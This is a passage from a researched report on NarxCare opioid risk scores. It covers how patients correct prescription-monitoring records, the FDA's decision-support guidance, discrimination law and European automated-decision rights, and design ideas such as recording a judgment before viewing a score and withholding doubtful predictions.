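| Where to start | The state program, in writing | The pharmacy | Each pharmacy on the report |
| Who gathers the evidence | The pharmacy, after the state contacts it | Not stated | The patient |
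| Who corrects the entry | The pharmacy | The pharmacy | The pharmacy, which also writes to the program |
| Deadline for a reply | 10 business days | None given | None given |
| Appeal | A hearing | None given | None given |

Oregon's procedure is the most favorable to patients. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Patient Prescription Correction Request* (2015), the program asks the pharmacy to investigate on the patient's behalf. If the state refuses the correction or misses its deadline, the patient can appeal, and at the hearing the state must prove its information is correct. In Indiana, the patient has to get her own prescription records from every pharmacy involved to show that one of them made a mistake.

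New Jersey's Administrative Code puts more responsibility on pharmacies by requiring each one to have a written procedure for handling patients' correction requests. The patient still has to explain the error, specify the change she wants and document the correct information. Wired quotes Oliva as saying states have made the process "very difficult", and it reported in 2021 that some states did not allow corrections at all.

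The Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Error Correction FAQ* warns that a change in a pharmacy's software may not reach the state database automatically, so a patient should ask whether the pharmacy has resubmitted the entry. Minnesota requires pharmacies to resolve errors within seven days of the original submission and may refer those that don't to the Board of Pharmacy. But pharmacies learn of many errors from automated reports, which may not catch a properly formatted entry under the wrong person's name.

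### When the federal right to an amendment applies

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on health privacy, gives a patient the separate right to ask a health plan, a pharmacy or almost any clinic to amend the information it keeps and uses to make decisions about her. The organization has 60 days to answer, or 90 if it explains the delay in writing. It can refuse if the information is accurate and complete, or if someone else created it and is still available to amend it. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the organization must attach to the disputed information.

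This right can help with a pharmacy's own record of a prescription the patient never collected. It also covers a doctor's note that she lied about her medicines. If the doctor insists that the note is accurate, the next clinician can at least read her side in her statement of disagreement.

A NarxCare report saved in a patient's chart is harder to change, because the clinic did not create it and can refer her to the state. The Florida Department of Health also tells clinicians that the report "is not a medical record". The HIPAA right may still apply, because it depends on whether the clinic keeps the report and uses it to make decisions about her.

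The HIPAA right does not usually extend to the state database, because an agency running a PDMP is generally not acting as a health plan or a provider. Patients then have only the rights that state law gives them. The Oregon Health Authority says HIPAA protects the information in its database, but Oregon's correction procedure goes further than HIPAA by entitling patients to a hearing.

### What a correction does to the score

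Bamboo Health tells patients that a physician cannot correct a NarxCare score, but the score should change once the PDMP data change. *Explain these Narx Scores* (2019), written when the company was called Appriss Health, recommends that a clinic's system request an updated score as soon as the patient arrives. But Ohio and Indiana let clinicians keep copies of reports in a patient's file, and correcting the database does not change those copies.

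Correcting the record may not lower the score much. Suppose a patient has one prescriber and one pharmacy, and the database wrongly lists a stranger's recent opioid prescription, from a second prescriber and pharmacy, under her name. With the sample tables in Bamboo Health's manual, removing the extra prescriber and pharmacy lowers her narcotic score by about 30 points. If the stranger's prescription also overlapped with hers by five days, the drop is about 50 points. Removing the stranger's dose would lower the score further, perhaps considerably if the dose was large. Still, a patient who spends weeks getting one small prescription removed could see her score fall only from 450 to 400.

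### When there is nothing to correct

Whether a pet's medicine counts as a data error depends on the state. In Minnesota, pharmacies must mark a prescription as an animal's. The Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Reporting Veterinary Prescriptions Frequently Asked Questions* explains that NarxCare then leaves the prescription out of the Narx Scores, the Overdose Risk Score and the daily MME. For Minnesota patients, this is an improvement on what Wired described in 2021. The prescription still adds to the report's summary totals of prescribers, pharmacies and prescriptions, so a hurried clinician could get the wrong impression.

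If a Minnesota pharmacy forgets to mark a prescription as an animal's, the owner can ask it to correct the entry. Ohio's reporting system has no separate field for identifying the animal. Pharmacies there report the owner's name and address with the animal's date of birth. The different birth date may keep the software from matching the prescription to the owner, but if it does match them, there may be no error for the owner to have corrected.

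A patient whose 15 prescribers all work at one clinic has nothing to correct, because every entry in her record is right. In Oregon she could appeal and get a hearing, but the state would win by showing that the entries were accurate. The man with one testosterone prescription and an Overdose Risk Score of 320 has nothing to correct either.

Bamboo Health tells patients who think their scores are wrong that the formula works the same way for everyone. That may rule out an arithmetic mistake, but these patients object to what the score implies about them. The company offers no review of that inference, so patients have to persuade a clinician to discount it. A letter from the clinic would help, especially if the doctor keeps it in the chart for the next person who sees the score.

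### Who enforces the company's advice

In its 2019 guidance, the company told clinicians that a worrying Narx Score should trigger "a discussion, not a decision". It said the scores "are not abuse scores" and that even a patient who scores above 650 may have a record her prescriber would expect. For scores that high, it also suggested discussing unsafe patterns with the patient and considering steps such as limiting her to certain pharmacies or tapering overlapping medicines.

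The company has since weakened its advice to patients. In an older information sheet on the Florida Department of Health's website, it told them that the scores were not intended to be "a basis for any clinical decision". It now says "the sole basis". The older wording meant that a doctor should rely on the prescriptions and leave the score out of the decision, but the newer wording lets him treat the score as a reason to refuse as long as he has another. He could easily cite the patient's high dose, although drug quantity already makes up half of her Narx Score.

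Nobody appears to enforce either version. Bamboo Health leaves prescribing decisions to clinicians and database access to the states, and it names no penalty for a clinician who ignores its advice. States do enforce the duty to check the database. According to the Michigan Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs' *Laws/Regulations*, a prescriber who fails to check it before prescribing more than a three-day supply of a controlled drug could face license sanctions. The department's summary lists no penalty for misreading the results.

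Michigan's database law requires investigators and prosecutors who use the data to consider the condition the patient is being treated for, but it doesn't require this of a clinician who uses the data to refuse her treatment.

### Complaints about a refusal

A patient who needs medicine soon has the best chance if she appeals to the people who refused it. She can ask the doctor to reconsider, then go to the practice manager or the hospital's patient advocate. If a pharmacist refused, the prescriber can call to explain the treatment, or the patient can try another pharmacy. Ward got his buprenorphine this way, but he convinced only one pharmacist, and other pharmacies were still turning him away three years later.

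Licensing boards are slower and have a different purpose. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy, which also runs the state's database, accepts complaints through an online form. *Filing A PHC Complaint with BPL*, slides from Michigan's Bureau of Professional Licensing, describes that state's procedure. Staff decide whether to close the complaint or investigate it. After an investigation, they can close it, consult an expert or bring formal charges. The clinician can then seek a settlement or a hearing, and can appeal a disciplinary decision to the Michigan Court of Appeals.

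The slides describe no appeal for the patient. The procedure can lead to discipline for the clinician, but it does not include ordering a prescription or changing a score. A patient whose doctor refused to prescribe opioids would also be complaining to the kind of body that disciplines doctors for overprescribing them. The doctor can cite her high score as evidence that he was being careful.

Neither the states nor Bamboo Health appears to publish how many patients request corrections, how many succeed, or how many then get their medicine. Figures on complaints about scores also seem to be unavailable. In the best-known cases, Kathryn was still trying to clear her record after a year, and Ward says the company ignored him when he contacted it. These cases may not be typical, because patients who got a quick correction would have had less reason to talk to a journalist.

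## Legal rights to an explanation, a review and an appeal

If a patient's prescriptions are all recorded correctly, she can't challenge her score by having the state database corrected, so she needs another way. In the United States, regulators could demand evidence from the company that makes the score, and discrimination law protects some patients. No US federal law gives patients the right to appeal against a score, though European law comes closer to doing so.

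### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software meant to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, 2026, explains the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

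- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from lab tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without dictating the decision.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

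NarxCare analyzes prescription records, so it should easily meet the conditions about images and medical information. Pharmacists count as health professionals, so the exemption can also cover software used at a pharmacy counter. The dispute is over whether a risk score is a recommendation and whether a clinician can review the basis for the score.

### How the FDA changed its position on risk scores

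An earlier version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, from September 2022, treated software as a medical device if it gave a "risk probability or risk score" for a disease or condition, because such software did not qualify as supporting a decision. Its examples of devices included software that identifies patients with possible opioid addiction from their medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographical data.

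Under that version, the Epic score would have been hard to exempt because it estimates the risk of opioid use disorder. The Overdose Risk Score would also have been hard to exempt if an overdose counts as a condition. The status of Narx Scores was less clear, since they measure exposure to drugs. NarxCare did not exactly match the FDA's addiction example, because Bamboo Health says the product uses only PDMP data and does not claim to diagnose addiction.

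The exemption depends on what software is intended to do, so Bamboo Health's description of its product matters. The company now says the Overdose Risk Score does not predict overdoses, and a regulator would have to decide whether that matches how the company presents the score to clinicians.

In January 2026 the FDA removed both the sentence about risk scores and the opioid example. It also promised "enforcement discretion", which means it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single output, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, points out that the FDA did not say that risk scores now qualify for the exemption (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

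One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A tool that predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours is still subject to oversight. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that assigns a single course of care to a patient with chronic low back pain, but it does intend to regulate software that does this for acute back pain after an injury. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in the March webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the urgent version fails the condition on independent review.

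None of the new examples involves opioids. Wang and colleagues, whose attempt to rebuild NarxCare's model appeared in February 2026, still present the deleted sentence as the FDA's position. They also argue that clinicians may be unable to review the basis for a NarxCare score, and the change does not affect that argument.

### Whether clinicians can review a NarxCare score

The FDA recommends several kinds of information that would let a clinician review a recommendation independently. The table compares them with what Bamboo Health provides for the Overdose Risk Score.

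| FDA recommendation | What Bamboo Health provides |
| --- | --- |
| Identify the inputs | A list for each version, with approximate weights |
| Summarize the method and the data behind it | The type of model and a description of the training data, but not the coefficients |
| Describe the results of validation studies | Figures for version 1, without the cut-off or the reason for assuming that half the patients died |
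| Show information specific to the patient, including missing data | The patient's prescriptions and general weights, but a score of 000 can mean either no prescriptions or missing data |

Bamboo Health does reasonably well on inputs and method, but worse on validation and on explaining an individual patient's score. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the test partly because the clinician cannot tell which variables most influenced the recommendation. Doctors have much the same problem with the general weights that Bamboo Health publishes.

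NarxCare could also fail the review condition when decisions are urgent. The FDA does not consider software to meet the condition if clinicians use it for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning, a concern it bases partly on automation bias. A doctor treating severe pain in an emergency department may not have time to read the list of prescriptions, although a primary care doctor renewing a monthly prescription does.

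Bamboo Health could respond that the guidance is not binding and that companies may find other ways to make a recommendation reviewable. The 2026 version also calls for less detail than the old one, a change Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with proprietary technology to welcome. The case that the Overdose Risk Score falls short is good but not conclusive, and only the FDA or a court could settle it.

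Even if NarxCare qualifies for the exemption, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can end it after finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences and giving notice and time for comment. Such a finding would require evidence of harm, which is scarce because nobody routinely records what happens to patients after a score leads to a refusal.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to withhold scores from patients. It covers recommendations to health professionals, but software that gives recommendations to patients is a device. A company that gave patients their scores with advice on what to do next could therefore face more regulation than one that told them nothing. Showing a patient her prescriptions should not alone lead to more regulation.

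### Two petitions against NarxCare

In May 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send Bamboo Health a warning letter and begin a mandatory recall, according to the FDA's public list, *CDRH Petitions*. The petitioners were Michael Barnes, the group's chairman, and Lynn Webster, who wrote the Opioid Risk Tool.

Webster described his reasons to Anson in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. He had reviewed the records of a doctor accused of improper prescribing entirely because of a risk score, and thought the records did not justify an investigation. He also argued that doctors need enough information about how a score is made to override it, and said he could find none that was public.

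The FDA rejected the petition on July 21, 2023, as "not within the scope" of its petition process, without deciding whether NarxCare is a device or whether the scores are safe. Federal rules exclude requests for enforcement actions, such as warning letters and recalls, from this process. AgencyIQ's *Want an investigation into data irregularities?* explains the exclusion in an account of another rejected petition. The FDA (2025) gave the same reason when it turned down part of a request about opiate contamination of poppy seeds.

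Two months after the rejection, Bamboo Health released the technical overview that lists the inputs to its scores. The release addressed part of Webster's complaint, though the petition may not have prompted it.

The Doctor Patient Forum, an advocacy group for people with chronic pain, tried a different approach in March 2025. Bev Schechtman and others asked the FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as a medical device, without asking for a recall. This request seems better suited to the process because it concerns what NarxCare is rather than how the company should be punished. As of April 2026, the FDA's list showed no answer.

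In February 2023 a coalition of software developers also petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance and follow the wording of the law more closely. That July, Barbara Evans asked the FDA to withdraw it, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by restricting doctors' professional speech. The FDA answered both requests in January 2025, a year before it dropped the sentence on risk scores.

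### Oliva's case for regulation

Jennifer Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that the FDA already has the authority to regulate these scores and should use it. She says the databases behind the scores were designed by and for law enforcement, not to improve patients' health. Clinicians now use the scores to decide on treatment, although nobody has measured whether they help patients. Since the FDA's job is to make sure diagnostic tools are safe and effective, she concludes that it should require evidence that these scores are too.

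In an earlier article, Oliva argued that the Fourth Amendment may require investigators to get a warrant before they search the databases. FDA review could make a score more accurate, and a warrant requirement could reduce the fear that leads some doctors to follow a score they do not believe.

Parts of her account need correcting. The early databases did mainly serve law enforcement, but NarxCare began with an emergency physician. Her claim that the scores have no external validation is too strong, given the pharmacy study by Cochran and colleagues. But no one has published evidence that patients do better when clinicians use NarxCare, so her main point stands. The 2026 guidance has made the FDA less likely to act, but it has not taken away the agency's authority, because the FDA cannot change the law through guidance.

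FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a common criticism of the old approach was that developers had to offer artificial choices even if medical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. Strict rules on scores would also affect tools that may do some good, and reviews of new versions could keep old ones in use. Version 1 of the Overdose Risk Score performed much worse on deaths from 2017 to 2023, so a slow review of its replacement could have hurt patients.

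The FDA can regulate one function of a product without regulating the others, which weakens this objection. Clinicians could keep using the list of prescriptions, which helps them spot dangerous combinations, while the company proved that the score adds useful information. Bamboo Health has already compared its scores with records of deaths, so publishing a cut-off and the score's accuracy at a realistic base rate should take little extra work.

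Lawyers who advise companies disagree about how much the FDA has changed its approach. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the new guidance as keeping many existing policies rather than making a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push toward deregulation and note that the FDA did not ask for public comment. They agree that the FDA used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated may endanger patients.

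Wang and colleagues propose oversight that gets stricter as a tool's effect on care increases. Their model is the FDA's 2018 clearance of the Apple Watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms. Apple supplied large clinical studies and reported performance by demographic group, so the agency could evaluate the product without examining its internal workings. Similar evidence for the Overdose Risk Score would answer most questions about its accuracy, but patients would still have nowhere to appeal.

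### Discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including most hospitals and large pharmacies. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a simple questionnaire. Since May 2025, the rule has required these organizations to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the ruling did not concern decision support tools.

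This rule does apply to a clinician's use of an opioid score. The newer Overdose Risk Score uses age and gender directly, so a hospital that displays it should know this and consider how to respond. The score's most heavily weighted input, a history of medication for opioid use disorder, arguably measures a disability. Narx Scores use none of these characteristics directly. The general ban on discrimination still applies to them, but it would be harder for a patient to prove that counting prescribers discriminates against people with complicated illnesses.

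The rule does not ban every use of age or sex. A hospital could defend the newer score by showing that middle-aged men die of overdoses more often. It must make reasonable efforts, but it does not have to guarantee an accurate score for each patient. Someone who believes a clinic has discriminated against her can complain to the Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services. She may also be able to sue, but in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled out damages for emotional distress in such cases.

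The Americans with Disabilities Act also covers doctors' offices and pharmacies, including those that receive no federal money. It protects people in treatment for opioid use disorder, though generally not people who currently use drugs illegally. In 2022 the Justice Department advised that a doctor's office breaks the law if it turns patients away because they take medication for the disorder. Ryan Ward might have had a claim against the six pharmacies that refused him buprenorphine, if they did so for that reason.

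The Act also protects people whom others wrongly regard as having an impairment. Kathryn could argue that the hospital wrongly treated her as an addict. The hospital would probably reply that it made a medical judgment about the danger of more opioids. Courts have often been reluctant to treat disagreements over medical care as disability discrimination. Her case would be strongest if the records showed that staff applied a fixed rule about scores and never assessed her individually.

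### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI law included a right close to the one opioid patients lack. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, including decisions to provide or deny health care. After an adverse decision, a person could learn the main reasons, correct errors in their personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

The law might have applied to a clinic that refused patients because of their scores, but it exempted some AI recommendations that take effect only if a health care provider acts on them. Many uses of a risk score would qualify. The legislature also delayed the law from February to June 2026 while politicians negotiated a narrower replacement. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of what such a right could look like than as a guide to what patients in Colorado can demand.

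State AI laws face federal opposition as well. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits could delay a law or lead a court to strike it down.

A narrower California law, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers. They may use AI to help review treatment requests, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds that the care is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own clinical circumstances. The decision cannot be based only on statistics about a group.

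This law would protect a Californian whose insurer refused to pay for her oxycodone because software rated her a high risk. It would not help if her doctor refused to prescribe the drug or her pharmacist refused to dispense it, since neither is reviewing an insurance request. She would also have a better way to appeal the insurer's decision than the doctor's or pharmacist's, because California offers independent medical review of many insurance refusals.

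A right to human review would help opioid patients less than it helps people whom a computer rejects automatically, because a doctor or pharmacist already makes the decision to refuse opioids. A second clinician who sees the same score and fears the same investigation may well refuse again. The California law's requirement that the reviewer consider the individual patient is more useful.

### When producing a score is itself a decision

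Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on her explicit consent. In most of these cases, she can still give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

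The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 can apply to a company that sells scores, even if its customer makes the final decision. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret.

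The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant nothing because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Opioid patients in the United States face this gap in the law when clinicians refer them to the database and Bamboo Health leaves the decision to clinicians.

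An opioid score would clearly meet some parts of the test, because software calculates it from personal data and losing pain treatment is at least as serious as losing a loan. It is less certain how strongly clinicians rely on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with poor credit scores in almost all cases. Nobody has measured how often Narx Scores lead to refusals of treatment, but US prescribers changed their decisions after only about 16 percent of opioid alerts in the study described earlier.

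If most clinicians treat a score as one fact among several, producing it would probably not count as a decision. It could count if a pharmacy chain refused everyone above 650, or in the case of Elizabeth Amirault, who says her nurse practitioner gave the score as the only reason. Article 22 still applies when a human merely approves what the software suggests. But the ruling concerned contracts with lenders, so a court would have to extend it to medical care.

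Prescription records are also health data, which Article 22 protects more strictly. An automated decision based on them needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in either case. A government that ran a scoring program would probably rely on such a law. These rights would not help an American patient at an American clinic, but they show that a legal system can hold the producer of a score accountable for it.

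### What a European explanation has to include

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result (C-203/22). A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it.

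The court suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For example, Bamboo Health might tell the patient in its worked example that her narcotic score is 632 but would be about 402 if her 15 prescribers counted as one clinic. She could show her doctor this explanation, whereas a list of coefficients would be of little use to either of them.

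A company cannot refuse the request simply by claiming trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Someone independent could then check a score without the model being made public.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to have the organization using certain high-risk AI systems explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It does not give a right to an appeal. The article covers uses listed in an annex to the Act, including emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for health care services. An opioid score in an ordinary consultation would probably not be on that list, even if it were high-risk as a medical device.

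Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make automated decisions easier to justify when they are needed for a contract. Neither proposal would give patients a stronger right to contest a score.

### Who has to prove that the computer is wrong

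A right to challenge a score may be of little use if the patient has to prove the error with information that only the company has. English criminal law is a cautionary example. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it seemed too burdensome for ordinary records, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

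In the same period, the Post Office was prosecuting people who ran its local branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing from their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, many for theft or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, told the jury in 2010 that the software was at fault, but she went to prison while pregnant.

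The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The presumption and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew about the software's problems both contributed to these injustices, and each made the other worse. Defendants needed evidence of a fault to overcome the presumption, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had that evidence.

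In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption. The consultation closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law. One difficulty is deciding which software a new rule should cover, because prosecutors use text messages and other routine digital records in many cases.

American doctors are not bound by any such presumption and are free to disbelieve a Narx Score. But in practice, a patient often has to show that her score is misleading before a clinician will disregard it, while the company keeps the coefficients and validation data to itself. In Oregon's hearings on prescription records, by contrast, the state has the burden of proof.

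A similar rule for scores would have to cover more than malfunctions. Horizon reported money missing when it was not, but an opioid score can mislead even when the software works as designed. The patient with 15 prescribers at one clinic would lose if the company only had to prove that it had counted her prescriptions correctly. To help her, the law would have to require whoever relies on the score to show that it predicts risk well for patients like her.

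## Designing tools that take the patient's report into account

NarxCare's formulas have no input for anything a patient says, and a new law would not by itself add one. Designers could train a model on patients' reports, show those reports next to the score, or let a patient's explanation change the result. Researchers have tested some of these ideas, mostly outside opioid care.

### Knee X-rays and reported pain

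Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale from the 1950s. Black patients and patients with low incomes tend to report more pain than other people with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or from problems in the knee that the grades don't capture. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues at several universities used a neural network to investigate.

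Leskovec's team trained a network to predict patients' own answers to a questionnaire about knee pain. If they had trained it on the doctors' grades instead, it would have learned to overlook whatever the doctors overlooked. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team trained the network on X-rays of 2,877 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, then tested it on 1,295 others.

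They measured the racial gap in pain with a regression:

pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so b is the difference in average pain between Black patients and other patients whose knees look equally bad. If adding a measure of severity lowers b from 10 points to 9, that measure accounts for 10 percent of the gap. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the actual gap, and the network's predictions for 43 percent. Results for income and education were similar. The network did worse when the researchers left minority patients out of the training data.

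The patients' reports seemed to contain information about their knees that the grades left out, so a patient who insisted that her knee was worse than it looked on the X-ray may have been right. Leskovec's statement to Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee" goes too far, because more than half the gap remained unexplained.

Later research gives reasons for caution. Dartmouth Health researchers trained networks on knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The c-statistics were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, well above chance, although nothing in a knee should reveal either habit. The networks had relied on incidental patterns in the data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* points out that networks can also recognize a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans. If a network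 could recognize race from knee X-rays, it might predict more pain for Black patients for that reason alone. The unexplained gap would then shrink even if the network had found nothing new in the joint.

Few researchers have since used patients' symptoms as the outcome when predicting how knee arthritis will progress. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviews 33 studies published from 2019 to 2026. Only two predicted worsening symptoms alone, while 14 predicted changes in the joint and eight predicted surgery. Nearly all trained their models on the same collection of X-rays, and only 27 percent tested them on outside data. The models that predicted surgery looked the most accurate, but whether someone has an operation depends partly on access to care, so their predictions partly reflect who can get treatment.

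An opioid model trained on recorded diagnoses has a similar weakness, since clinicians do not record all the misuse they recognize. Developers could instead train a model on what patients report about pain and daily functioning, and use it to find people whose pain needs better treatment. In the Kroger pharmacy study by Cochran and colleagues, the patients the narcotic score rated too high had unusually severe pain, so prescription records may well contain useful signs of pain. Nobody appears to have built such a tool for opioid patients.

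### Errors in self-report and reasons to misreport

*Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* calls self-report the gold standard for measuring pain but lists several limits. Patients must be able to communicate, a clinician's bias can influence the result, and nobody can report pain continuously. People also use pain scales differently, so one patient's 6 may be another's 8.

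A simple model shows how this affects a score. Suppose the number a patient gives is her true pain plus a random error. The reliability of her answer is then

reliability = variance of true pain ÷ (variance of true pain + variance of error)

If true pain has a variance of 4 and the reporting error has a variance of 1, the reliability of reported pain is 0.8. In a linear model with reported pain as the only input, the error shrinks the weight on pain to 80 percent of what it would be without error. If the model also includes prescription counts that correlate with pain, some of the lost weight will move to them. A hurried question at the front desk can therefore make a patient's report seem less informative than it is. Averaging four reports with independent errors would raise reliability to 0.94.

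*A Progressive Risk Formulation for Enhanced Deep Learning based Total Knee Replacement* (2024) suggests adjusting pain scores against a baseline to account for differing pain thresholds. This would help track whether an individual patient is improving. But an adjustment that treated a group's higher average score as only a difference in how its members report pain would have removed the difference that Leskovec's team set out to explain.

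Deliberate misreporting is harder to correct. The Opioid Risk Tool added points for a family history of addiction, so a patient who knew the scoring had a reason not to mention one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 patients misuse opioids and 160 of them admit it in an anonymous survey. If the other 800 patients all truthfully deny misuse, then 40 of the 840 denials are false, or 5 percent. Now suppose that patients who admit misuse lose their prescriptions, and only 40 admit it. Then 160 of the 960 denials are false, or 17 percent, which is only slightly below the 20 percent a doctor would have assumed without asking. A developer who tested the question only in the anonymous survey would greatly overestimate how useful it is when prescriptions depend on the answer.

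Designers can make it safer for patients to answer honestly by using the answers to offer more help, such as naloxone or a pain consultation, and never as automatic grounds for refusal. They can also favor information that someone can check, such as a patient's explanation of her record.

### When the clinician sees the score

Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to look at Narx Scores early in the visit so they know about a patient's exposure to controlled drugs. This can prevent a dangerous combination, but a doctor who has already seen a score of 650 may listen to the patient differently.

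The doctor could instead record a judgment before seeing the score. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who wrote down a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not slow them down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found experimentally that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though people liked those designs least.

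Recording a judgment before seeing the score protects patients from wrong scores, but it may also lead doctors to dismiss correct ones. When most of a score's flags are false, the protection is probably worth that risk, although no trial has tested this with opioid prescribing. A doctor could ask about pain, medicines and other prescribers, write down a plan, and then open the database with the patient watching. If he changes the plan, he can note which prescriptions led him to do so. He should tell her at the start that he will check, so that the questions do not become a test of her honesty.

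The state's database administrator chooses which panels NarxCare displays, but clinics whose own record systems show the scores in the patient's chart would have to change those systems too.

### Withholding a score or explaining it

Software could also hide a prediction that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians in nine states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They assessed three patients without AI and six with it. For half the clinicians, the software replaced doubtful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

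The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the software had marked it as doubtful.

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm that it was not one. The increase in missed treatment was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, though that comparison was exploratory. Clinicians always saw the cases without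 AI first, so fatigue may also have contributed.

The experiment made the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The software therefore withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A real tool would have to guess which predictions were wrong. If NarxCare hid the scores of patients at clinics with rotating staff, a doctor might take the missing score as reassurance and forget to ask about a past overdose, so the screen would need to show a question in place of the score.

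Explanations have mixed effects too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in Nature Medicine, in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percent, and an answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1 percent. Bad explanations misled physicians less. Physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 percent with explanations and 25.8 percent with the AI's answer alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations helped physicians judge when to be confident.

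A fluent paragraph given to a patient to explain her risk score could persuade her to drop a valid complaint. A list of the prescriptions that raised the score would give her something to check.

### Language models and the patient's words

Unlike NarxCare's formulas, a language model can process explanations that patients give in sentences. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to compare a patient's statements with a summary of her medical record. Its labels include contradiction, agreement, and a clinically important fact missing from the record. If a patient says she has stopped a medicine that the record lists as active, the system marks a contradiction.

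These labels would not fit Kathryn's explanation well. She agreed that pharmacies had dispensed the drugs but said her dogs had taken them. An opioid tool would need a label for statements that accept an entry but change what it means.

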